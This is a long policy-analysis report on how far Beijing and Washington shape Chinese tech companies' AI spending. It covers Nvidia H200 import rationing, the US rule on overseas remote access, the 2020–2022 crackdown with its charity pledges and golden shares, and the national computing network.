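If the NDRC refuses, the company can spend its $200 million on Huawei processors, rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or keep the money. Only the proposed ratio would have directly forced it to buy other chips. Reports of the purchases that went ahead do not show whether officials imposed the ratio.

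### The H200 block and the partial retreat

Reuters reported in late January 2026 that Beijing had approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with conditions still to be settled. But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May that the company had earned no revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress on 14 July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. American conditions may have contributed to the delay, but Nvidia already had licensed customers by May.

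By then Beijing had begun to relax its restrictions. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek in July that they could buy a limited number of H200 chips. Two people familiar with the matter attributed the change partly to soaring demand for AI processors. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, noted that the total might be under 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

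Later that month, Beijing was still pressing AI companies directly to use more Chinese chips, according to market sources cited in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026). The H200 approvals therefore look more like rationing than a change of policy.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, adds that other companies might follow. The two deliveries were worth about $400 million, or 0.4% of the four large companies' likely capex in 2026. Even 200,000 chips would cost $4 billion, or around 4%.

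The deliveries matter more for training than one would expect from their price. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which are weaker than the H200. Ten thousand H200s are enough for a much larger training run than V3's, although leading American companies now use far bigger clusters. Officials could relieve an urgent shortage at one or two laboratories without letting Nvidia regain much of the Chinese market.

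Washington had licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each company, but Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong. This was presumably meant to let the companies use Nvidia chips while reserving mainland data centres for Chinese ones. Hong Kong is poorly suited to this because it is short of both land and electricity. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H200s draw roughly 140 megawatts, and several companies would have been looking for that much power at once. Meanwhile, Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

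In September China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 chips they planned to buy. The chip is for high-end professional computers, and some executives expected it to fall outside American export restrictions. The ministry told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify.

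*China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, Liu's original report, connects MIIT's request with companies' difficulty finding enough computing to run chatbots and agents. This concession is more awkward for Beijing than the one on the H200. Officials had rejected the RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier because they thought domestic chips could replace it, and Chinese chips are best at inference. If officials were ready to allow a workstation chip for inference, Chinese factories were probably producing too few processors even for work that domestic chips can handle.

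The companies won these concessions without having to defy the government. They reported a shortage of chips, and officials could see its effects in delayed models and unserved customers. The government wants both Chinese AI and Chinese chips to succeed, and these aims conflict whenever domestic supply falls short. When that has happened, officials have allowed in some Nvidia chips, though in small numbers and, for inference, a year late.

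### The American rule of November 2026

Renting computing power abroad had been the companies' main way to avoid both governments' controls. Chinese customs officers have no authority over a server in Johor, and American rules had mostly governed where chips were shipped, not who used them remotely. Chan reported that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access to overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

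The US government moved to close that route on 16 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the rule, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen this arrangement before.

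The rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as such a company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if the owner of chips already abroad starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold.

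The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H200s, which need around one megawatt. Chinese hyperscalers lease about two gigawatts overseas, so nearly any site they use for serious training will exceed the limit. Splitting a cluster among small buildings does not avoid the limit, because linked data centres count together.

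Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. ByteDance has sites or projects in four of those five countries.

An exemption for commercial recommender systems lets ByteDance keep using Nvidia chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, provided that the computing serves only that purpose, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Data-centre operators must check their customers' identity and ownership. A company that trained a language model overnight on servers reserved for recommendations would put the operator's exemption at risk, but an outsider might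 find the training hard to detect.

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls and said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It did not specify any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The government had spent much of the previous fifteen months keeping such chips out of the mainland. Its protest at losing access to them overseas fits that policy fairly well, because Nvidia chips in Malaysia help Chinese companies train models without taking many mainland orders away from Huawei.

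Nvidia also stopped shipping the H200 to China that month, Chan reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Nvidia then assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). Beijing's permission to import some H200s had lost most of its value within three months of the first reported deliveries.

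### The budget shift of December 2026

Two weeks after the American rule took effect, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. The report, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, relies on four anonymous sources, and none of the companies responded to it.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering redirecting as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. If it lost access to Nvidia altogether, most of the money would go to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, but the sources gave no figure for Alibaba or ByteDance. The companies had not settled the amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce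 the rule.

| Company | Where more of the money may go | Existing interest in the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame, with Huawei still its largest domestic supplier | Largest shareholder in Enflame |
| Alibaba | T-Head | Owns it |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, alongside Huawei and Cambricon | Designs them |

Half of 30 billion yuan is a modest sum for Tencent, less than a fifth of the capex it booked in the September quarter alone. If Tencent's capex payments stay near their present level, they should total about 260 billion yuan in 2027. The original Nvidia plan equals about 12% of that, and the possible shift about 6%. The comparison is loose, because 30 billion was a minimum and some of the Nvidia budget may be rent, which falls outside capex. But Goldman estimates that Chinese companies used to spend between half and three-quarters of their capex on foreign chips, so Tencent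 seems to have made most of its move away from Nvidia well before December.

The companies may also not spend all the money they divert from Nvidia, because Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand. Three of the Reuters sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. One expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba had already warned that it might cut its plans. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the rule's effect will depend on enforcement and domestic manufacturing capacity.

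Software is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for smaller models. Chen reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their processors to run SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B by the day of its release in November. But the model is far smaller than those Tencent or Alibaba trains, and the chips only had to run it, not train it. Z.AI, a Beijing start-up, had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model after the rule disrupted its access to computing.

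### Beijing, Washington or the companies' own interest

The new American rule is the most likely immediate cause of the December shift. The companies acted within weeks of it, mostly with money meant for overseas computing, and the size of the change depends on American enforcement. No one has reported a new instruction from Beijing that would explain the timing. Beijing could have issued one without publishing it, but the companies would then have less reason to wait for clarity from Washington.

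Beijing's earlier restrictions still matter because they limited the companies' later options. Without them, Tencent could have spent 2026 filling mainland data centres with H200s while Washington and Nvidia still allowed it, and would now depend less on Malaysia and Huawei. The companies' stakes in Chinese chipmakers explain their choice of supplier better than they explain the decision to leave Nvidia. The companies had asked for more than 400,000 H200s that summer and had kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, which they would hardly have done if they already preferred domestic processors for all their work.

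On the mainland, Beijing's refusal probably accounts for most of the missing purchases in the first half of 2026, because Washington had agreed to the sales, the companies had applied and Nvidia had stock. At $20,000 each, 400,000 H200s would have cost $8 billion, or about 8% of the four companies' likely capex for 2026. That is a generous estimate of the spending Beijing blocked that year, because other companies were among the applicants and buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. It excludes Nvidia's better chips because Washington would not license them.

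Some of the money that companies were blocked from spending on Nvidia chips went to Chinese ones. ByteDance gave Chinese chips a larger share of its 2026 budget partly because of official pressure. But companies could also rent Nvidia chips overseas, which moved part of their computing further from the government's control, or buy less. Such pressure may partly explain Tencent's low capex in the September quarter of 2025, when officials were questioning companies about the H20 and stopping orders for the RTX Pro 6000D.

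The licensing deadline on 17 February may help show what caused the December shift. If Washington grants licences generously and the companies return to renting Nvidia chips, American policy was the cause. If they stay with Chinese suppliers anyway, either the domestic chips have become good enough or Beijing has extended its guidance to computing abroad, which none of the reports so far describe.

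## The 2020–2022 crackdown, charitable pledges and golden shares

In a campaign from 2020 to 2022, Chinese officials stopped a share sale, fined technology companies and made it clear that the industry should do more about inequality. Tencent and Alibaba each promised 100 billion yuan in response. This is the closest Beijing has come to moving large sums of private technology money by political pressure, but five years later Tencent had reported spending only about 15% of its promise.

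### From Ant to Didi

In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was about to list its shares there and in Hong Kong. Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. Gordon (2021), in *Alibaba CEO defends company’s $15.5 billion donation to China’s ‘common prosperity’ drive*, put the size of the sale at $36 billion. Regulators had good reason to be concerned, because Ant arranged very large volumes of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. They had known about this for years but acted nine days after the speech.

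In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to choose between its platforms and its rivals'. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York at the end of June. Two days later the CAC, the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review of the company and soon had its app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the CAC fined it 8.0 billion yuan the following month.

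Officials thought China could withstand the crackdown. Carnegie Endowment researchers point to economic growth of 8.4% in 2021, high technology share prices and a belief within the party that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. In the summer of 2021, the government also wiped out most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

"Common prosperity" is Xi Jinping's term for reducing inequality. On 17 August 2021, a party meeting he chaired called on rich people and companies to give more back to society. In the last two weeks of August, at least 73 companies listed in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen used the phrase in their filings, according to a Bloomberg count relayed by 林. That was less than 2% of the filings Bloomberg checked, but the companies included some of China's largest.

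### What Tencent and Alibaba promised

Tencent committed 50 billion yuan to "sustainable social value" in April 2021, nine days after Alibaba's fine, and another 50 billion to common prosperity in August, the day after Xi's meeting. The second sum was for rural development, people with low incomes, basic health care and education. Tencent set no fixed deadline. TechNode (2021) counted both pledges as part of a wave of giving by nearly every large Chinese technology company.

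Alibaba followed in September with a pledge of 100 billion yuan by 2025, about two-thirds of its net profit for the previous fiscal year. The ten initiatives in Alibaba (2021) ranged from improving conditions for gig workers to helping small companies sell abroad. The only one with a published budget was a 20 billion yuan fund for Alibaba's home province of Zhejiang, which Beijing had chosen as a pilot zone for common prosperity.

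Both companies kept control of the money. Tencent created its own department to run the programmes, and Alibaba set up a committee under Daniel Zhang, then its chief executive. Simon Hu, the head of Alibaba's charity, said most of the 80 billion yuan outside the Zhejiang fund would go to programmes that used the company's own platforms, according to Jane Zhang's *Alibaba elaborates on how it will use its 100 billion yuan*, published in a newspaper Alibaba owns. Alibaba's shopping sites could sell farm produce, its health unit could improve rural services and its travel agency could bring in tourists. Such projects may help farmers, but they also bring Alibaba merchants and customers, so it's hard to tell how much of the pledge the company would have spent anyway.

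### What they spent

Tencent's accounts include a line for its social value and common prosperity programmes. The figures come from its annual reports for 2021 (Tencent (2022)), Tencent's accounts for 2023 and Tencent's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), in billions of yuan:

| Year | Social programmes | Capex | Programmes relative to capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.7 | 33.4 | 2% |
| 2022 | 5.8 | 18.0 | 32% |
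| 2023 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 16% |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 76.8 | 3% |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 79.2 | 3% |
| Total | 15.4 | 231.3 | 7% |

At the 2025 rate, Tencent would need another 33 years to spend the remaining 85 billion yuan. The line consists mainly of donations and expenses, so it may leave out investments that Tencent also counts towards the pledge. It also omits some donations, since Tencent donated 2.05 billion yuan in 2021, three times the figure in the table. Using that number would raise the five-year total to only 16.7 billion yuan.

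The programmes were a burden in 2022, when they cost Tencent almost a third as much as its capital spending. Tencent then cut them by more than half as the political campaign faded, and officials did not publicly object.

The money has gone to many causes. Tencent set up funds for basic science, health care and environmental technology in 2021, and it built an emergency platform that directs people to nearby defibrillators. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) has headings on basic science, cultural heritage and emergency preparedness. Some of this spending fits national priorities, but such scattered grants have little in common with a state technology programme.

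Alibaba's spending is harder to trace because much of the plan ran through its ordinary businesses. In June 2025, the year of the deadline, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wrote that the company had put the real effects of its social work ahead of the total amount invested. His account gives outsiders no way to check whether Alibaba spent the 100 billion yuan.

### How a golden share works

Golden shares gave the state a more lasting position in the companies. The arrangement usually has four steps:

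1. A state fund sets up an investment company. The main fund is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry established.
2. That company buys about 1% of a subsidiary in mainland China, usually one that holds licences to publish news or video. It does not buy shares in the parent company.
3. The purchase agreement gives the state investor special rights, such as a seat on the subsidiary's board.
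4. The state investor appoints a director, who may be a serving official.

The stake in ByteDance followed this pattern. On 30 April 2021 an investment company with three state owners bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, according to Euronews (2021). It paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to public records found by Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price values the whole unit at only 200 million yuan, so the state was clearly paying for the rights rather than a share of the profits. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner* identified the new director as Wu Shugang, a government official.

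| Parent company | Subsidiary | Date | State holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | April 2020 | 1% |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | 1% |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Antler Information Technology | January 2023 | 1% |
| Tencent | A culture and media unit in Shenzhen | October 2023 | 1% |

Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, has disclosed more about its terms than the others. Its state investor can appoint one of the unit's three directors, according to Yang and Goh (2021). Weibo's American filings also describe a veto over certain content decisions and future financings of the unit. The CAC holds the Alibaba stake through a fund it fully owns, and used the stake to tighten control over the video site Youku and the browser company UCWeb, according to Sayari (2026), a commercial data firm. The subsidiary's new director has the same name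 as a mid-level CAC official, though that alone doesn't prove they are the same person. The rights attached to the Tencent stake are less clear.

These are all media businesses, and the obvious purpose of the golden shares is to control content. ByteDance told Yang and Goh that its unit related only to some of its Chinese video and information platforms and held some of the licences those platforms needed. But the state's rights may extend beyond content. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the state's director at ByteDance had a say in the unit's business strategy and investment plans and could appoint its chief censor.

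Suppose ByteDance's executives want to spend $10 billion on a data centre in Brazil. If the parent company, registered in the Cayman Islands, pays through a foreign subsidiary, the decision need not go before the Beijing unit's board. If they instead buy Huawei servers through the Beijing unit, the state's director can question the purchase and vote against it, but the other two directors can still approve it unless the unit's charter gives the state's director a veto. None of the known terms lets the state's director order the group to spend money on something else.

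TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Congress in March 2023 that the Communist Party had no voting rights in ByteDance, according to Business Insider's *TikTok parent ByteDance has special stock owned by China's government* (2023). His statement doesn't rule out the state having a vote in a subsidiary. The board seat probably matters most as a source of information, since a director can see documents that the CAC would otherwise have to request. It is also a permanent reminder to the other directors that the same officials control the unit's licences.

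### What the campaign cost

Gordon reported that Alibaba's market value fell from a peak of $840 billion in October 2020 to $455 billion a year later. The antitrust fine was less than 1% of that loss, and America's Nasdaq index rose by about 30% over roughly the same period, so neither the fine itself nor a worldwide fall in technology shares can explain the loss.

Share price moves on individual days are better evidence of the cause. Alibaba's New York shares fell about 8% when the exchange suspended Ant's listing and about 13% on 24 December 2020, when the market regulator announced its antitrust investigation. They rose in April 2021 after the regulator announced the fine, presumably because investors thought the worst was over. Fear of what officials might do next seems to have cost shareholders much more than the fine did. Regulation was not the only cause, since Alibaba was also losing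 shoppers to the discount retailer Pinduoduo and to ByteDance's Douyin.

Alibaba's shares fell almost 4% on the day it announced its common-prosperity pledge. At the company's October valuation, a fall of that size equaled about $18 billion, slightly more than the $15.5 billion pledge. Investors worried that the donation would reduce profits without protecting Alibaba from further regulation.

The effect on sales is harder to isolate because Shanghai was under lockdown for much of April–June 2022. Alibaba's revenue slipped 0.1% that quarter and Tencent's fell about 3%, which Fortune (2022) called unprecedented.

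Tencent's results for late 2021 are more informative. Its advertising revenue fell 13% in the last quarter, and the company attributed the slowdown partly to new rules on education, property and insurance advertisers and on advertisements that appear when an app opens. Its games revenue grew 34% abroad and 1% in China, where the government had just limited minors to about three hours of play a week. An acquisition and an accounting adjustment raised the foreign figure, so the rules do not explain the whole difference. Tencent acknowledged that the rules had hurt growth because minors spent less and developers had to work on compliance instead of new content.

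Tencent's capital spending fell 46% in 2022, to 18.0 billion yuan. US chip controls began only that October, so they can hardly have caused most of the decline. If Tencent had kept spending at its 2021 rate for two more years, it would have invested 25 billion yuan more in servers, buildings and similar assets, well above the 15.4 billion it has reported spending on social programmes in five years. The crackdown was only partly responsible for this shortfall. Lockdowns also hurt Tencent's customers, and the company had decided to stop pursuing cloud revenue "at all costs". Still, the campaign may have reduced investment in computing by more than it raised for charity, just before ChatGPT made that computing much more valuable.

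Tencent also began to reduce its stakes in other companies. In December 2021 it decided to distribute 457 million shares in the online retailer JD.com to its own shareholders. The shares were worth about 102 billion yuan at the end of that year, roughly as much as Tencent's two pledges combined. Officials' dislike of the large internet companies' networks of shareholdings probably encouraged the decision.

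The cost to start-ups is the hardest to measure. By 2024 Chinese venture capital funds were raising less money than at any time in almost a decade, according to Leia Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The crackdown was one of several causes she identifies:

- Rules on asset management in 2018 had already restricted the largest domestic source of private funding.
- Washington threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges over disputes about auditing, which made it harder for investors to sell their stakes.
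- President Biden's order of August 2023 on American investment in Chinese AI and chips led many foreign funds to leave before it took effect.

Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. The asset-management rules came two years before the crackdown and Biden's order came after it, so the overall decline does not measure the damage the crackdown did. State investors filled much of the gap, providing 82% of new commitments to venture funds in 2024. Whether or not Beijing intended it, the retreat of private money gave officials more influence over young AI companies. It had much less effect on the four large companies, which fund most of their investment from their own businesses.

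### The turn back towards the companies

Beijing began to relent while the campaign was still under way. In April 2022 the party's Politburo promised to finish its special "rectification" of internet platforms and return to normal supervision. That was seven months before ChatGPT launched, so the weak economy must have mattered before AI did. Growth was 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment was 21.3% in June 2023, according to the Carnegie researchers. Concern about falling behind in AI then gave officials another reason to leave the companies alone.

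The old cases took longer to close. Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023. In July, regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and Tencent's payments arm about 3.0 billion yuan.

On 17 February 2025 Xi held a symposium with private entrepreneurs in Beijing, his first since 2018. Jack Ma, Pony Ma of Tencent and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended. Xi told them that private business had broad prospects and promised action against arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and levies. He also asked entrepreneurs who had become rich to help bring about common prosperity, so he had not abandoned the aim of the earlier campaign.

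Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell about 7% that day, a loss of some $2.4 billion, after Robin Li did not appear, although no official had criticised the company. More than two years after the crackdown had eased, investors evidently still thought political favour could affect a technology company's profits.

### What the 2025 law protects

The national legislature's standing committee passed the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. The law promises private companies equal treatment and equal market access. It forbids officials from imposing fees or fines without a legal basis or forcing companies to hand over money or property, and describes corporate charity as voluntary. It also restricts officials who pursue companies in other provinces for profit, a practice that has mainly hurt smaller businesses.

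The protection depends heavily on how an official makes a demand. If a city government sent Tencent a written order to donate 1 billion yuan, Tencent could point to a clear breach of the law. But if an official said that Beijing would welcome a contribution, and Tencent then announced one, Tencent would have no order to challenge and the donation would count as voluntary. Companies made the 2021 pledges more or less in this second way, so the law would probably not have prevented them.

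Much of the law consists of general principles, and Chinese courts answer to the party. The law also affirms the party's leadership of the private economy. The CAC reportedly issued an order against Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D four months after the law took effect, and none of the companies took the regulator to court over it. The law will probably help a small manufacturer facing a greedy local government more than it will help Alibaba facing a central regulator.

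A provision of the law that bears more directly on AI supports capable private companies in leading major national research projects. Ministries could cite it when inviting Tencent or Alibaba to run one, but it doesn't oblige either company to accept or to share its computing power with a rival.

### Command or restraint

On one reading, the crackdown proved that the party-state can make the technology companies do what it wants. Within days, officials stopped one of the largest share sales ever planned. Didi gave up its American listing, and Tencent and Alibaba together promised 200 billion yuan without any published order. Their founders had no court, newspaper or political party through which to resist. If the leadership could do this for equality, it could presumably do it for AGI, which it might consider far more important.

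But in most of these examples, the state was blocking something. It also obtained promises quickly, but it was much less successful at getting Tencent to spend what it had promised, and apparently made little effort to do so. It came closest to making rivals cooperate in September 2021, when the industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services. Tencent opened WeChat to rivals' links in stages, and Alibaba's main shopping site began to accept WeChat's payment service only in September 2024. This took three years, even though sharing links and payments is far simpler than training an AI model together.

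Officials may instead have learned restraint from the losses. The Carnegie researchers describe a new kind of review that requires officials to assess the economic effects of new regulations, especially on business confidence. The treatment of the games industry in December 2023 is stronger evidence. A regulator published draft limits on spending in games, and Chinese games companies lost about $80 billion of market value in a day, with Tencent's shares falling 12%. Within weeks the official responsible had lost his post and the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website. In 2021 regulators had let much larger losses continue for over a year.

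But officials may have learned to avoid public shocks without giving up control. They later gave the companies instructions on Nvidia chips privately, one purchase at a time, without setting off a comparable collapse in share prices. Restraint that comes from a weak economy could also fade if growth recovers or leaders come to see AI mainly as a matter of national security.

The second reading seems more accurate for large, visible demands on the companies' money. If Beijing ordered Tencent and Alibaba to hand over a substantial part of their AI budgets, their share prices would probably fall once investors found out, making it harder to raise money for more chips. Officials would then need the companies to keep contributing for years, but Tencent more than halved its common prosperity spending within two years of its 2022 peak.

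## The national computing network and private investment in it

On 31 July 2026 the NDRC said a national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) of new direct investment by 2030. It expects companies to provide most of the money, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were already on course to spend nearly that much. Officials have more say over where the companies build and how they get electricity than over how much they spend.

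### From "East Data, West Computing" to the six networks

Most of China's demand for computing is in the east, while many of its large wind and solar farms are in the north and west. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", which encourages companies to build data centres inland and assigns those sites work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, describes it as China's fourth great transfer of resources, after projects in the 2000s that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

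The plan created eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. The hubs now hold more than 80% of China's AI computing, according to Economic Daily's *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026). But they include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu, where companies had plenty of reasons to build anyway, so the 80% figure is a poor measure of how much computing the plan has moved west.

In April 2026 the party's Politburo listed the computing network as one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water, electricity, communications, underground city pipes and logistics. The NDRC has since added three zones for planning data centres and power supply together, which gives the "8+10+3" layout in official documents.

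China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. EHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) reports that the industry ministry, MIIT, wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, which requires growth of about 40% a year. At the past year's pace, China would get there around the end of 2027, so the companies could meet the target easily unless the chip shortage slows them down a great deal.

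### Who will spend the 4 trillion yuan

The NDRC presented the 4 trillion yuan for computing as an estimate, not a budget. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, attributed the figure to unnamed "relevant institutions", but gave planned investment for the power grid (over 5 trillion yuan) and city pipes (about 5 trillion), according to 刘 (2026), in *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*. State companies own the grid and will largely build what the government asks of them. Jiang said computing relies mainly on enterprise investment and would leave enormous room for private money, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

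Spread evenly over five years, 4 trillion yuan is 800 billion a year:

| | Billion yuan a year |
|---|---|
| NDRC figure, yearly average for 2026–2030 | 800 |
| Four companies' capex, 2025 | about 370 |
| Four companies' capex, 2026, with ByteDance at its May plan | about 680 |
| Four companies' capex, 2026, with ByteDance at its $70 billion ceiling | about 945 |
| Rhodium Group's forecast of Chinese AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | 932 |

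If the four companies kept spending at the lower 2026 rate, they would invest 3.4 trillion yuan by 2030, or 85% of the NDRC's figure. Some of that will go on offices and data centres in places like Malaysia and Brazil, which presumably don't count. If a quarter of the spending fell outside the network, the companies would still account for almost two-thirds of that figure. They made most of these plans before Jiang spoke, and for commercial reasons.

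Chinese officials often use "new" simply for investment made during a period, and the NDRC published no baseline. If the word instead means investment on top of the 490 billion yuan that Renmin University researchers expected technology and telecoms companies to put into AI in 2025, the yearly total would have to reach about 1.3 trillion yuan, nearly 40% above Rhodium's forecast for 2026.

State television seems to have counted technology companies' own capital spending as investment in the network. 央视's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), a report on who was rushing to invest in the network, listed Tencent's capex of 52.8 billion yuan in the June quarter and the growth rates of Alibaba's and Baidu's capex. It called the Alibaba and Baidu spending "computing" capex, though the 75% it gave for Alibaba was the growth in the company's total capex. China Mobile, the largest state telecoms company, spent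 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026. Tencent's total capex in the same period was more than five times that amount.

Direct state investment looks smaller still. Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of it in procurement documents for 2024, up from 2.4 billion in 2023, according to Malay Mail (2025). The 2024 figure is about 3% of the NDRC's yearly average. Procurement documents will omit some projects, but direct state investment would still look smaller unless they omitted a great many.

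The ministries' figures are hard to reconcile. MIIT expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030, which is less than the NDRC's estimate for computing even though the category ought to be broader. Adding the two would be misleading. The NDRC's estimate is best read as a forecast of spending that officials welcome and would like some credit for.

They are also trying to organise it. In August the NDRC set up a coordination mechanism with grid operators, telecoms companies and suppliers of computing, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). At a meeting in September it pressed ministries and local governments to draw up lists of projects and share information about them with banks (NDRC (2026)). A place on such a list could help a small data-centre operator that needs a loan, but it matters much less to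 ByteDance, which had just turned down some of the money banks offered it.

### Land, power and permits

A company that wants to build a large data centre in China needs a site, approval for its energy use and a connection to the grid. Officials control all three, and they have controlled sites more strictly since early 2025, when the NDRC began a nationwide review of data-centre projects. The NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March that year and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. According to Reuters' source, developers would have to show an agreement with a buyer for the computing power and meet a minimum rate of use.

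The projects that fail these tests are mainly speculative. Tencent can be its own customer, but a county government that has built a server hall in the hope of attracting tenants cannot. Although the programme is supposed to mobilise investment, the state puts a good deal of effort into stopping it. Officials cancelled or abandoned over 100 projects in the eighteen months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. 证券時報's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) reports that the NDRC was still warning in July 2026 that regions must not all rush in at once.

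Energy approval and efficiency rules push builders towards cool, windy places. Regulators measure efficiency by dividing all the electricity a data centre uses by the electricity that reaches its computers. The national average was 1.48 when Beijing set a target of 1.25 for large sites. For a data centre with 100 megawatts of computers, moving from the average to the target would cut the power draw from 148 megawatts to 125, mostly by reducing the power used for cooling. Inner Mongolia's climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year. New data centres in the hubs must also get at least 80% of their power from renewable sources, which was previously only an aspiration, according to Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency.

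Low electricity prices are the most advertised attraction of inland sites. Renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia costs around 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for a site that draws 100 megawatts all year would cost 307 million yuan. If power in an eastern city cost 0.65 yuan, the annual bill there would be 569 million yuan, so moving inland would save about 260 million yuan a year. That would matter to a company that leases out data centres, since Dagong Credit puts electricity at 60–70% of a data centre's operating costs. But at the $38 million a megawatt that Epoch AI estimated for the VNET campus in Ulanqab, a 100-megawatt AI data centre would cost some 25 billion yuan to build and equip. The annual saving is about 1% of that, so it might determine where a company builds but not how much it budgets.

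Local subsidies are smaller. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in computing vouchers, and has set up a 3 billion yuan investment fund, according to 廉 (2026). Tencent's capex in the September quarter was more than 600 times Hohhot's annual subsidy budget.

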